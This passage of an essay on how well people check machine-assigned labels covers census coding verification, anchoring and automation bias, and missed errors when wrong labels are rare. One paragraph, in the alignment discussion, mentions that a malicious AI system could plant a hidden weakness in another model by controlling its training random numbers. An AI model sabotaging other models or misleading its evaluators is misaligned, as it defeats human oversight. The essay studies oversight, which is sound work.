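When a comment is labelled "toxic", the checker knows the word and has read the comment, but reading it more closely won't settle whether the label is correct, because people disagree about where rudeness ends and toxicity begins.

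### Classes that only experts can tell apart

Fine-grained classes divide a familiar kind of thing into similar varieties, such as species of bird or models of car. Non-experts have built some well-known fine-grained datasets by checking labels. One of them, CUB-200-2011, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. According to *Automated dataset generation for image recognition using the example of taxonomy* (2018), its makers downloaded the photographs from Flickr and had crowd workers filter them, without supervision by biologists.

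Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, recruited volunteers who already knew about birds for a collection of 48,562 photographs of North American birds. The volunteers were significantly more accurate than paid crowd workers. Bird experts who examined CUB-200-2011 and ImageNet for the study found that at least 4% of the class labels were wrong.

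Asking more non-experts doesn't solve the problem, because people who have never heard of a species all lack the same knowledge. Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that, for fine-grained classes, one expert's label is better than the average of ten from a crowd.

Non-experts cannot check some labels from the photograph alone. One ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, and the two snakes look almost identical to a non-expert. Volkov's team confirmed the correction with a reverse image search, which traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

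Before labelling anything, the same team's annotators took groups of related classes, looked through the images and wrote a working definition of each class. They only have to do this once per class, so the time it takes is spread over many images. ImageNet's validation set, for example, has 50 for each of its 1,000 classes. The preparation helps with labelling from scratch as much as with checking. On a large job, people who have learned the classes may therefore gain less from suggestions than newcomers seem to.

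Checking also forces people to answer at the classifier's level of detail. In *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"* (2020), participants chose how specific a label they wanted for photographs of birds. They chose the species 36% of the time and a broader group, the family or order, about 60% of the time. People who knew more about birds tended to choose more specific labels. An amateur who would correctly write "duck" may therefore be unable to check a label that names the species of duck.

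Reference pictures can replace some of the knowledge a checker lacks. In *Scalable Annotation of Fine-Grained Categories Without Experts* (Gebru, Krause and colleagues, 2017), crowd workers looked at example images of two types of car and answered the question "Are these two cars the same?" The researchers used the answers to merge 15,213 types of car into 2,657 classes that people could tell apart by sight. For 92 types of Honda Accord, the result had an average overlap of 81% with an expert's grouping.

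When the workers reported a difference, there usually was one, but they could overlook subtle differences. Two of the pickup trucks, for example, differed only in a small opening in the bumper. A checker who compares a photograph with reference pictures of the proposed class is likely to make the same kind of error, seldom rejecting a correct label but accepting a wrong one when they miss the detail that distinguishes the two classes.

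### A valid label or the best one?

The crowd workers who built ImageNet were asked about one class at a time and did not know what the other classes were. Tsipras and colleagues call this way of asking somewhat leading. ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds, and a worker who is asked about one without knowing that the others are also classes has little reason to look for the differences. If a search engine returned the wrong breed, the worker would probably accept it. The search results therefore determined many of the labels.

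ImageNet still shows the effects. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that it contains groups of duplicate images in which each copy has a different label. Tsipras and colleagues also found pairs of classes for which annotators often accepted both labels on images of either class. For some of these pairs, even the best classifiers did no better than chance at telling the two classes apart, probably because the search results had mixed them and the workers had not separated them.

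A checker can be right to accept several labels for one image. By Volkov's count, a third of the validation images contain objects from more than one class. One photograph has the official label "computer mouse", but it also shows a keyboard, a space bar, a desk, a mobile phone, a hoodie, a T-shirt and a window shade, all of which are ImageNet classes. A checker should accept all eight labels, but someone asked for the best label has to pick one, and may not pick the mouse. In Tsipras and colleagues' sample, 2,156 images contained several objects. For 650 of them, most annotators chose something other than the official label as the main object.

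When an image shows only one object, though, accepting several breeds means at least some of the answers are wrong. People can give inconsistent answers without noticing because each question comes separately. *The Future of Facts* reports something similar in language models. After being trained on a new answer to a question, the models gave only that answer when the question was open-ended, but confirmed both the old and new answers when asked about each in turn.

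Even two versions of a yes/no question can lead to different labels. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023) collected images that people thought a classifier might get wrong, with labels such as "bird", "canoe" and "coach". One group of raters said whether the label applied to the image. Another group saw a machine's prediction of whether it applied and said whether the prediction was right. The researchers counted an image as a clear yes or a clear no if at least two-thirds of the answers agreed, and as ambiguous otherwise.

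Of the 8,326 images that both groups judged, 35.8% changed category. Only 15 went from a clear yes to a clear no or the reverse. Almost all the changes were into or out of the ambiguous category:

| | Still ambiguous | Became a clear yes | Became a clear no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,673 images that were ambiguous when raters judged the label alone | 1,787 | 1,561 | 325 |

Another 1,078 images went from clear to ambiguous. Some answers moved towards the machine's and others moved away from it. The share of raters who thought the label "canoe" applied to one picture rose from 16% to 71%, in line with the machine's answer. For another picture, the share who thought "bird" applied rose from 32% to 93%, even though the machine's answer was no.

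The wording may not explain all of the change. The two groups were different people, and only the second received guidelines and had to give a reason whenever they said the machine was wrong. The researchers had also selected these images because people or models disagreed about them, so answers would probably change much less for ordinary photographs.

How often raters disagreed depended heavily on the label. Of the study's 215 images labelled "coach", 187 were ambiguous, compared with three of the 55 labelled "graduation". A photograph of a man shouting beside a pitch may not show whether he is a coach. Raters' answers also varied by location. For one image, 92% of the American raters accepted "bird", while 86% of the Indian raters were unsure.

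"Toxic" is probably more like "coach" than "graduation", although none of these raters judged comments. A moderator who asks whether somebody could reasonably call a comment toxic will accept the label more often than one who asks whether they would have chosen "toxic" over "rude" or "sarcastic". The second moderator has to work out their own label first. Unless the instructions specify which question to answer, two careful moderators can disagree without either making a mistake.

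### Is evaluating work easier than producing it?

The belief that checking a label is easy resembles a broader claim in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. If so, AI systems could do much of the alignment research while people concentrate on judging the results.

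Leike's examples include sport, where spectators can recognise great play they could never match, and consumer products, where comparing smartphones is far easier than building one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check. Leike also cites the machine learning conference NeurIPS, where a paper typically takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. Committees that reject most papers would often agree by chance, however, so this agreement is weaker evidence of reliable reviewing than it seems.

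Leike also gives cases where checking can be harder than doing the work. Signing your name is easier than judging whether a signature is yours. If people can't safely run a program that may contain a hidden flaw, rewriting it themselves, which would be like working out the label from scratch, could be easier than finding the flaw.

John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, objects that people often can't see what is wrong with the things they judge. He expects that close study would reveal flaws in most of the goods in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He bought them anyway because he didn't know what to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix what buyers don't notice. He expects alignment research done by AI to have the same problem.

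Wentworth's and Leike's arguments are partly about different claims. Wentworth's refrigerator example shows that evaluation can be hard, but building a better refrigerator would be harder still. Leike's argument depends on more than evaluation being easier than doing the work, because people can rely on work they haven't done themselves only if their checks catch the flaws that matter.

The same distinction applies to a crowd worker who accepts a label naming the wrong breed of terrier. The worker doesn't know that ear shape matters, just as Wentworth doesn't know what to look for in a refrigerator. The worker couldn't have named the breed either, so checking was no harder for them than labelling. But their approval adds almost no evidence for the search engine's label, and anyone who treats it as confirmation will trust the label too much.

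*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that three AI models were better at judging the steps of their own mathematical solutions than at producing correct steps. However, a model that approved every step would be right exactly as often as its steps were correct. The three models beat that score, so they did some real checking, but they may still have missed most of the errors.

Sun and colleagues tested nine models on solutions with the right answer but flawed reasoning. Each model could solve at least 94% of the problems, but the best caught only 83% of the flawed solutions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 52%. The models often solved the problem themselves and approved the solution because the answers matched, despite the flawed reasoning. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one and left the reasoning unchanged, four other models reversed between 50% and 87% of their mistaken approvals.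 Working out the answer is a good way to check an answer, and therefore a class label, but it can miss errors in the reasoning behind it.

Labelling is too simple a task to settle the larger argument. Naming a dog takes about a second, so a check can't save much, whereas checking a research paper instead of writing one could save months. On the other hand, a label is simply right or wrong, while a flaw could be anywhere in a paper or program. A classifier's mistakes also aren't designed to deceive the checker. Leike warns that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate, and describes how a malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used to train it. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would have no reason to check those numbers.

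## Wrong labels accepted because the checker has seen them

Someone who accepts the label "wolf" for a photograph of a husky may not know how the two animals differ. A second person who labels the photograph without seeing the label "wolf" might make the same mistake. The fourth premise concerns the extra mistakes that people make only because they have already seen an answer. Statistics offices were looking for such mistakes in the 1960s, when clerks rather than classifiers assigned the labels.

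### Checking the work of census coders

Census coders assign code numbers to written answers, such as "brain surgeon" for occupation. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes how the Swedish statistics agency organised and checked this work. Coding the 1970 census took more than 300 person-years, and error rates of 10 to 20% were not uncommon for occupation and industry.

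In dependent verification, a second person reads the description, looks at the first coder's code, and changes it if they think it is wrong. In independent verification, at least one more person codes the same description without seeing the first code. A clerk or a computer then compares the codes, and a rule settles any disagreement. In the 1960 US census, the independent system used three coders, and the majority decided. In 1970, it used a third coder only if the first two disagreed.

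Dependent verification is quick, fairly cheap and easy to organise. Independent verification costs more because the office has to code every checked item again and hide the first code, for example by having coders write on separate forms. Statistics Sweden took dependent verification more or less for granted until it heard about the US Census Bureau's results, and in 1967 it tested its own checkers.

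The test used forms from the 1965 census that checkers had already been through. Three especially skilled coders each recoded a sample without seeing anyone else's codes, and the code that most of them chose served as the reference. Comparing it with the codes before and after checking showed how many errors the checkers had removed. These are the results for an easy question and a hard one in one of the four subsamples:

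| | Relationship to head of household (one-digit code) | Industry (three-digit code) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before checking | 19 of 1,147 | 80 of 548 |
| Wrong after checking | 9 | 53 |
| Share of errors removed | 53% | 34% |

Nearly 15% of the industry codes were wrong before checking, and about 10% were still wrong afterwards. The checking added more than 20% to the cost of coding.

The shares in the last row show the net reduction in wrong codes, which can be lower than the share of wrong codes that checkers caught. A checker who replaced one wrong code with another caught the error without removing it, and any correct code that a checker spoiled cancelled out a successful correction. The checkers must therefore have caught at least 34% of the wrong industry codes. The reference codes were also uncertain, since the three skilled coders all agreed on only 86% of the industry items. Lyberg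 thinks the method probably made dependent verification look somewhat worse than it was. Even so, Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that checkers left half of all wrong codes unchanged.

Difficult descriptions could explain some of these misses, but they seem unlikely to explain all of them. A second coder working independently would also have got some of these items wrong. To leave as many errors as the checkers did, though, that coder would have had to repeat the first coder's exact mistake on roughly two-thirds of the items the first coder got wrong, and ordinary coders were wrong on only about one industry code in seven.

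### Why the better coders should go first

Offices usually gave the checking to their best coders. Lyberg uses a simple calculation to argue that this is a mistake. The calculation assumes an office with two groups of coders of equal size, one that miscodes 10% of items and one that miscodes 20%, and that people in either group catch half of the errors in the work they check.

- If the weaker group codes and the better group checks, 20% × 0.5 = 10% of the codes are wrong at the end.
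- If the better group codes and the weaker group checks, 10% × 0.5 = 5% are wrong.

In the first arrangement, the better coders spend all their time checking, and the result is only as accurate as if they had done the coding themselves and no one had checked it.

The argument can hold even if the weaker coders are worse at checking. If they caught only 30% of errors, 7% of the codes would still be wrong after checking. The usual arrangement would match that only if the better coders caught 65% of the errors, more than the Swedish checkers caught in either column of the table. Planners suggested putting the best coders on production for both the 1965 and 1970 censuses, but managers resisted the idea.

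When a classifier does the first round of coding, the same calculation suggests that halving its error rate reduces the final errors as much as adding a checker who catches half of them. But if the errors that remain after the classifier improves are mostly near misses, the checker may catch a smaller share of them.

### Death certificates and a misleading total

A later American study seems at first to support dependent verification. *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) examined how well different methods measured the error rate of the people who coded the medical conditions on death certificates. To estimate the true error rate for 8,973 certificates from 1974, the researchers had an expert code each one independently, then adjusted for the experts' own mistakes.

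| Method | Estimated error rate of the original coders |
|---|---|
| Independent expert, adjusted (the best estimate of the truth) | 4.27% |
| Three independent coders, majority rule | 3.75% |
| Dependent verification | 3.67% |
| Two independent coders, with an expert settling disagreements | 3.05% |

Dependent verification came almost as close to the truth as three independent coders did. Its raw estimate was closer still, at 4.24%. (The 3.67% allows for ambiguous cases, in which checkers would normally have changed a code without counting it as an error.)

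The raw estimate was so close only because two kinds of mistake cancelled out. The checkers caught 811 of the original coders' 1,180 errors (69%) and missed 369. They also rejected 357 correct codes, which brought the number of errors they reported to 1,168. That total was nearly right, but almost a third of the codes on their list were correct. An office monitoring its coders would have been satisfied with the total, even though using the list to correct the data would have left the 369 missed errors in place.

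Even this detection rate was probably better than usual. The checkers were among the best coders in the unit, knew that researchers would review their work, and were under no time pressure. In ordinary work during the 1973 data year, coders could earn sizeable cash awards for high output, and agreeing was the quickest way to finish because checkers had to retype a record only if they changed it.

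Using dependent verification, the office estimated the 1973 error rate at 2.5%. When it switched to three independent coders for the 1974 data, the estimate rose to 3.2%, although the staff and instructions were almost the same. According to Harris and French, earlier studies had found that dependent checkers missed between 30% and 70% of errors, depending on the difficulty of the coding, and rarely rejected correct codes.

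Independent verification also had a weakness, because nobody notices an error that both coders make. Two independent coders, with an expert to settle disagreements, reported 852 errors. Even if all of these were real, they caught no more than about 72% of the 1,180 errors, hardly better than the 69% that the dependent checkers caught under favourable conditions. A majority could also be wrong, since the independent expert accepted the majority's code only about 80% of the time when two of the three original coders outvoted the third.

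So hiding the first label doesn't guarantee a good check. Its main advantage is that the second person has to do the coding. A checker who sees the first label can agree with it without doing any work, and the 1973 pay scheme rewarded checkers for doing so.

Harris, in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, shows how missed errors can affect decisions about whole batches of work. Suppose an office accepts a batch if a checker finds no more than seven errors in a sample of 90. If 14% of the codes are wrong, the sample will contain about 13 errors on average. A checker who catches them all will accept the batch about 5% of the time, while one who misses half will find six or seven on average and accept it about 71% of the time. Harris also notes that dependent verification works better for codes that need little judgement, such as sex, age or place of birth.

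### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on an initial suggestion, whether it comes from a person or a machine. A coder who has just read a colleague's code may start from it and look for reasons to change it, instead of weighing all the possible codes equally. Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine. The Swedish and American clerks were checking other people's work, so anchoring could have contributed to their missed errors, but automation bias could not.

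Both are hard to tell apart from a plain wish to save effort. In 2012 Lyberg and three other survey researchers used social psychology to explain why dependent verification fails. As Beck and colleagues summarise it, their explanation has four parts. People try to save mental effort, and they use rules of thumb instead of judging each case afresh. Liking or trusting the source can override their reasoning. They also expect a system to be logical, so they may assume there is a reason for a code that looks odd.

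Two of those researchers, Stephanie Eckman and Frauke Kreuter, later worked with Beck to test the first three parts on AI suggestions, in the experiment with greenhouse gas figures. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, and based the wrong ones on errors that language models had made on the same kind of table. The first three tables were meant to give participants an impression of the AI, so the researchers scored only the other seven, four of which had wrong suggested figures.

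Having to type in the right figure after each rejection made participants miss more errors, but it also led to fewer false rejections, so their accuracy did not drop. It was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, although this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. (These percentages come from the 2025 preprint. The journal version, which appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, reports the same main findings.)

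Saving effort may be only part of the reason that false rejections fall. Someone who has a vague feeling that a figure is wrong can reject it with one click, but if they have to supply the right figure, they must look for it in the table and may find that the suggestion was correct. An organisation that mainly wants its checkers to catch the classifier's mistakes would still be worse off.

First impressions had no meaningful effect. Participants did about equally well on the last seven tables whether the first three suggestions had all been right or all wrong. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference either.

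Participants' opinion of AI was the strongest predictor of their performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more correct figures, but they caught more errors and were more accurate overall. They had an advantage in this task because more than half of the figures that counted were wrong. If a classifier were nearly always right, sceptics would have few errors to catch and could wrongly reject many correct labels.

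### Which errors people caught

The experiment also compared different kinds of error:

| Error in the suggested figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented, for example with two digits swapped | 82% |
| From the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | About 77% |
| Wrong according to the rules for what counts | 31% |

People could catch a misspelt figure by comparing it with the table, and a figure from the wrong column by also checking the heading. To catch the last kind of error, they had to understand the rules, for example that a figure must cover the whole company. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but more than two-thirds of participants accepted these errors.

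Some of the missed errors in the table probably came from misunderstanding the rules rather than from automation bias. One of the correct suggestions, the figure for the technology company BlackBerry, was accepted by only 21% of participants. To see why it was right, they had to know that companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two different ways. If people had trusted the AI whenever they were unsure, most would have accepted the figure, so they apparently judged it for themselves and got it wrong.

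Wrong suggestions did not slow participants down. They spent an average of 54 seconds on a table with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on one with a correct figure. A supervisor therefore can't use a long pause to spot a bad label on a task that takes nearly a minute, even though people in the laboratory took slightly longer to reject a near-miss label than to accept a correct one.

Every participant saw a suggestion for every table, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors they missed were due to seeing the suggestion. Someone who had misunderstood the rules might have picked the same wrong figure from the table without a suggestion. To separate the two causes, researchers need people to label the same items with and without suggestions.

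### The same items with and without a suggestion

Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, had such data for four sets of images. For each image, they compared how often annotators chose a class when software proposed it and when they saw no proposal. Annotators chose the class more often with the proposal in all four sets:

| Images | Chose the class unaided | Chose it when proposed | Offset (δ) |
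|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 73.8% | 78.6% | 0.10 |
| Turkeys | 73.3% | 78.0% | 0.22 |
| Mouse bones | 73.2% | 85.0% | 0.36 |
| Plankton | 86.2% | 91.9% | 0.58 |

Most of these increases look modest, but they are averages over all the proposals, and most proposals were classes that the majority would have chosen anyway. The researchers found that the chance of accepting a proposal rose almost in a straight line with the share of people who would have chosen that class unaided. They described it with the formula

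A = δ + (0.99 − δ) × p

where A is the chance that an annotator accepts the proposed class, and p is the share of annotators who would choose it unaided. The offset, δ, is the chance of accepting a proposal that nobody would have chosen. The 0.99 allows for the occasional rejection of even an obvious class.

According to the formula, proposals do the most harm when software suggests a class that few people would choose unaided, which is often a wrong one. If only 10% would choose a class unaided, the formula predicts that 19% of annotators will accept it when it is proposed for CIFAR-10, 29% for turkeys, 43% for mouse bones and 62% for plankton. For plankton, the proposal would make annotators about six times as likely to choose that class, even though the average increase for plankton was under six percentage points.

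These predictions are rough because they assume that the straight line holds for unlikely classes as well as likely ones. For CIFAR-10, a simpler way of estimating the offset gave zero instead of 0.10, so people may rarely accept an absurd label for an everyday object. The pattern across the four sets still makes sense, because most people can confidently name a cat or a lorry without a suggestion, while plankton are unfamiliar. Schmarje and colleagues note that annotators also tend to accept less likely proposals when the image is poor.

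Suggestions can have a much larger effect when the right answer is a matter of opinion. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, crowd workers decided which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, applied to quotes from conversations in New York about the pandemic. Five people judged each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the themes that the language model GPT-4 had picked. When other workers saw GPT-4's picks, the majority chose between 81% and 87% of them.

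The overlap was high whether or not the workers knew the suggestions came from an AI. This suggests anchoring more than automation bias, although people who saw only "Suggested tags" may have guessed a machine was involved. The format of the suggestions made some difference. All five workers agreed with 8% of GPT-4's choices when they had not seen them, and with 38% when the suggested themes were already highlighted on the screen.

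The workers may have agreed with GPT-4 because its suggestions included themes they would otherwise have overlooked, so this doesn't prove that they accepted wrong labels. But their agreement could no longer show whether GPT-4 was right. GPT-4's output scored 0.47 against labels from unaided workers on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and surplus labels. The same output scored 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Anyone who had tested the model only against the second set of labels would have thought it far more accurate.

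### When the source is a machine

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, June 2026) separates anchoring from automation bias more clearly, in an experiment with teachers' marks. Education experts reviewed the same student work, which came with a deliberately inaccurate score, either too harsh or too lenient. Some experts believed that a person had given the score, and others that an AI had. The researchers then measured how far each expert's revised mark was from an objective rating.

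When the score was too harsh, the experts' marks ended up 22% further from the objective rating if they believed the score came from an AI rather than a human. The researchers detected no such difference when the score was too lenient. An inaccurate human score can also anchor the experts' marks, so the 22% is the additional effect of attributing the score to an AI.

A general faith in computers would have affected lenient scores as well. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to the experts' view of the AI, which they credited with more ability and responsibility when its score was harsh. Perhaps a severe marker looks more rigorous than a generous one. If something similar happens with classifiers, checkers may be less willing to overrule one that flags too many comments as toxic than one that flags too few, but nobody in this experiment was checking class labels.

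Wrong suggestions can also mislead doctors. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and others, radiologists at every level of experience rated mammograms less accurately when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category than when it suggested the right one. Some of that difference may come from right suggestions helping, so it overstates the harm from wrong ones.

Experts can also make the opposite mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average, but seeing extra information that the AI lacked did.

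The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence, although the two overlapped. If a radiologist suspects disease because of a faint shadow on a scan, and the AI predicts disease because of the same shadow, the AI's agreement adds less than a second opinion based on something else. A checker makes the same mistake when they feel reassured that a classifier's label matches their first impression of a blurry photograph, because the same features of the photograph may have led to both.

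Experts don't always defer to machines. Whether they do seems to depend on what they think of the machine and on the kind of error it makes, so simply telling checkers to trust the classifier less could make some of them worse at judging labels.

### How accuracy can survive missed errors

Although checkers miss many errors, several studies found no loss of accuracy when people worked from suggestions. Annotators analysing Czech sentences were about as accurate with a program's help as without it, and those marking up descriptions of business processes did better with suggestions. Schmarje and colleagues cite a study of 54 people in which proposed labels improved speed and accuracy, and another, on texts about medical diagnosis, in which suggestions helped without introducing noteworthy bias.

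The Penn Treebank's grammatical tagging results show how both findings can be true. The program mistagged 7.8% of the words. After annotators corrected its output, 4.0% of the tags were still wrong, compared with 5.4% when annotators tagged by hand. The annotators may have introduced some of the remaining errors themselves, so they missed at most about half of the program's errors, in line with the Swedish rule of thumb.

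The program made so few errors that the annotators could have missed up to 69% of them and still matched the accuracy of their unaided work. If it had been wrong on 20% of words and they had missed half of those errors, 10% of the tags would have been wrong, nearly twice as many as by hand. Whether suggestions improve the final labels therefore depends at least as much on the classifier's accuracy as on the checker's.

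The final labels can be better than a person would have produced alone, even though the checker accepted half of the classifier's mistakes. This is good news for somebody building a dataset, who cares about the total number of errors, but less reassuring for an organisation that employs a checker specifically to stop those mistakes.

Errors may also be more systematic and less random when people correct suggestions than when they work unaided, according to a study cited by Beck and colleagues. Lyberg points out that random coding errors tend to cancel out in overall statistics. For example, a cook miscoded as a baker offsets a baker miscoded as a cook. But if a classifier keeps coding cooks as bakers and the checkers miss half of these errors, the census will report too few cooks and too many bakers.

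Something similar happened with the New York quotes. Unaided workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest reason people gave for their own vaccination decisions. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19, tying it with "getting back to normal" as the second most common reason. A health department could draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels. Asking more people to review the same suggestions would probably not reveal the problem, since most would agree.

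## Missed errors when wrong labels are rare

When a classifier makes fewer errors, the person checking its labels may catch a smaller share of them, even if the errors are no harder to see. People have good reason to let more doubtful labels pass when wrong labels are rarer, and experiments on searching for rare objects suggest that they often do. Halving a classifier's error rate can therefore reduce the errors in the final labels by less than half.

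### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to analyse yes/no decisions based on uncertain evidence. It separates two reasons a checker might accept a wrong label. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well they can tell right labels from wrong ones. The criterion is how much evidence against a label they want before rejecting it. For example, a checker might accept the label "wolf" on a picture of a husky because they can't tell the two animals apart (low sensitivity), or because they notice that the muzzle looks odd but want more evidence before rejecting the label (a high criterion).

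The theory assumes that each item gives the checker some amount of evidence that its label is wrong. Wrong labels usually give more evidence than right ones, but the amounts vary and overlap. In the standard version, the amounts for right and wrong labels form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and d′ is the distance between their averages. The checker rejects every label for which the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. With a lower criterion, the checker catches more wrong labels but also rejects more right ones.

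Suppose a checker wants to be right as often as possible, and regards missed errors and false rejections as equally bad. They should reject a label only if it is more likely to be wrong than right, which depends on the prevalence, *p*, as well as on the evidence. If half of all labels are wrong, a slightly odd muzzle is enough. If only one label in a hundred is wrong, most photographs with a slightly odd muzzle will have the right label. The best criterion, measured from the average for right labels, is

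criterion = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

and the checker then has a

detection rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. If d′ is 2 and 1% of labels are wrong, (1 − p)/p is 99 and its logarithm is 4.6. The detection rate is Φ(1 − 2.3), or about 10%. For 1,000 labels and the same sensitivity, the formula gives:

| Prevalence | Detection rate | Missed errors | False rejections |
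|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 79 of 500 | 79 of 500 |
| 20% | 62% | 76 of 200 | 36 of 800 |
| 10% | 46% | 54 of 100 | 16 of 900 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 of 10 | Fewer than 1 of 990 |

When the classifier improves and its wrong labels fall from 500 to 200, the checker still misses almost as many as before. When 1% of labels are wrong, the checker examines 1,000 labels for each error caught. The checker's criterion for calling a label wrong minimises total mistakes, so these misses are not a sign of carelessness.

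A checker who considers missed errors worse than false rejections should use a lower criterion. At 1% prevalence, if a missed error were 99 times as bad as a false rejection, the best criterion would be the same as at 50%. The checker would again catch 84% of the errors, but would also reject about 157 correct labels.

Real checkers need not behave this way. They may not know the prevalence, or may adjust to it too little or too much.

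### Searching for rare targets

Most of the evidence comes from studies of visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. Overlooking a target is equivalent to missing a wrong label. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. They told participants roughly how common tools would be. Ten of the participants could not change their answers:

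| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% |

The standard formulas, applied to these averages, give a sensitivity of about 3.7 at all three prevalences, as if only the participants' criterion had changed. An ideal observer with that sensitivity would have missed about 3%, 10% and 21% of the tools. The participants missed more than that even when tools were common, but their miss rate rose by a similar amount as tools became rarer.

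Low prevalence affects experts too. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal workload over many months. Three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, and the added cases hardly changed the prevalence. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% when they read the same 100 mammograms as a separate set. Clinical work differs from a test in other ways, however, and Fleck and Mitroff cite an earlier study that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy.

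Rarity also matters when there is only one object to judge, as is often the case when checking a label. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, students classified pictures of single white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% were cancerous, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority of seven answers slightly raised the miss rate, because a majority vote helps only if each person is right more often than not. If three independent checkers each caught 10% of wrong labels, a majority vote would catch only about 3%.

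A particular kind of error can be rare even when errors in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a checker who often sees huskies labelled "wolf" might catch that mistake but miss one that the classifier makes once a month.

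### Judging, stopping early or pressing the wrong key

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, list three possible causes: people want more evidence before reporting a target, they stop searching too soon, or they press the wrong key.

Fleck and Mitroff attribute such misses to pressing the wrong key. Their other ten participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Before these corrections, they missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools as tools became rarer, much like the first group. After the corrections, the figures were only 4%, 10% and 10%. False alarms did not increase, so the improvement is hard to explain by a change of criterion alone. Apparently, participants had often seen the tool but had already pressed "absent", the answer they had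 been giving repeatedly. The experiment was small, though, with only 20 rare tools for each person to find.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) report in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that later work has not supported haste as a general explanation. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that haste explained radiologists' misses, since radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

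The evidence for a shift in criterion is much broader. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was 1.8 standard deviations higher on average, a very large effect. Their sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but the direction was consistent. The researchers found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

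When targets are rare, people may both change their criterion and stop searching early. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that people's criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" both varied with prevalence. They concluded that people set one threshold for judging each object and another for giving up the search. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes the role of giving up early, at least for dynamic displays.

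How to reduce missed errors depends on their cause. Someone checking the label on a photograph of a single dog has little to search, so stopping the search early should matter less than their criterion for calling a label wrong. Stopping early could matter more if the dog is somewhere in a crowded street, or if the evidence against a job code is at the end of a long description. An undo key is a simple precaution for someone who answers every second or two, but it can't help them catch a wrong label they never noticed.

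How reliable a machine's advice is can also affect how long people search. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, cues sometimes highlighted the wrong object. When cues were usually right, the wrong ones made people less accurate than they were on the same picture without a cue, and people answered "absent" sooner when cues were present. Neither effect appeared when cues were less reliable. Someone checking a classifier that is nearly always right is in a similar situation, although highlighting an object is not the same as naming it.

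### When rarity makes people reject more

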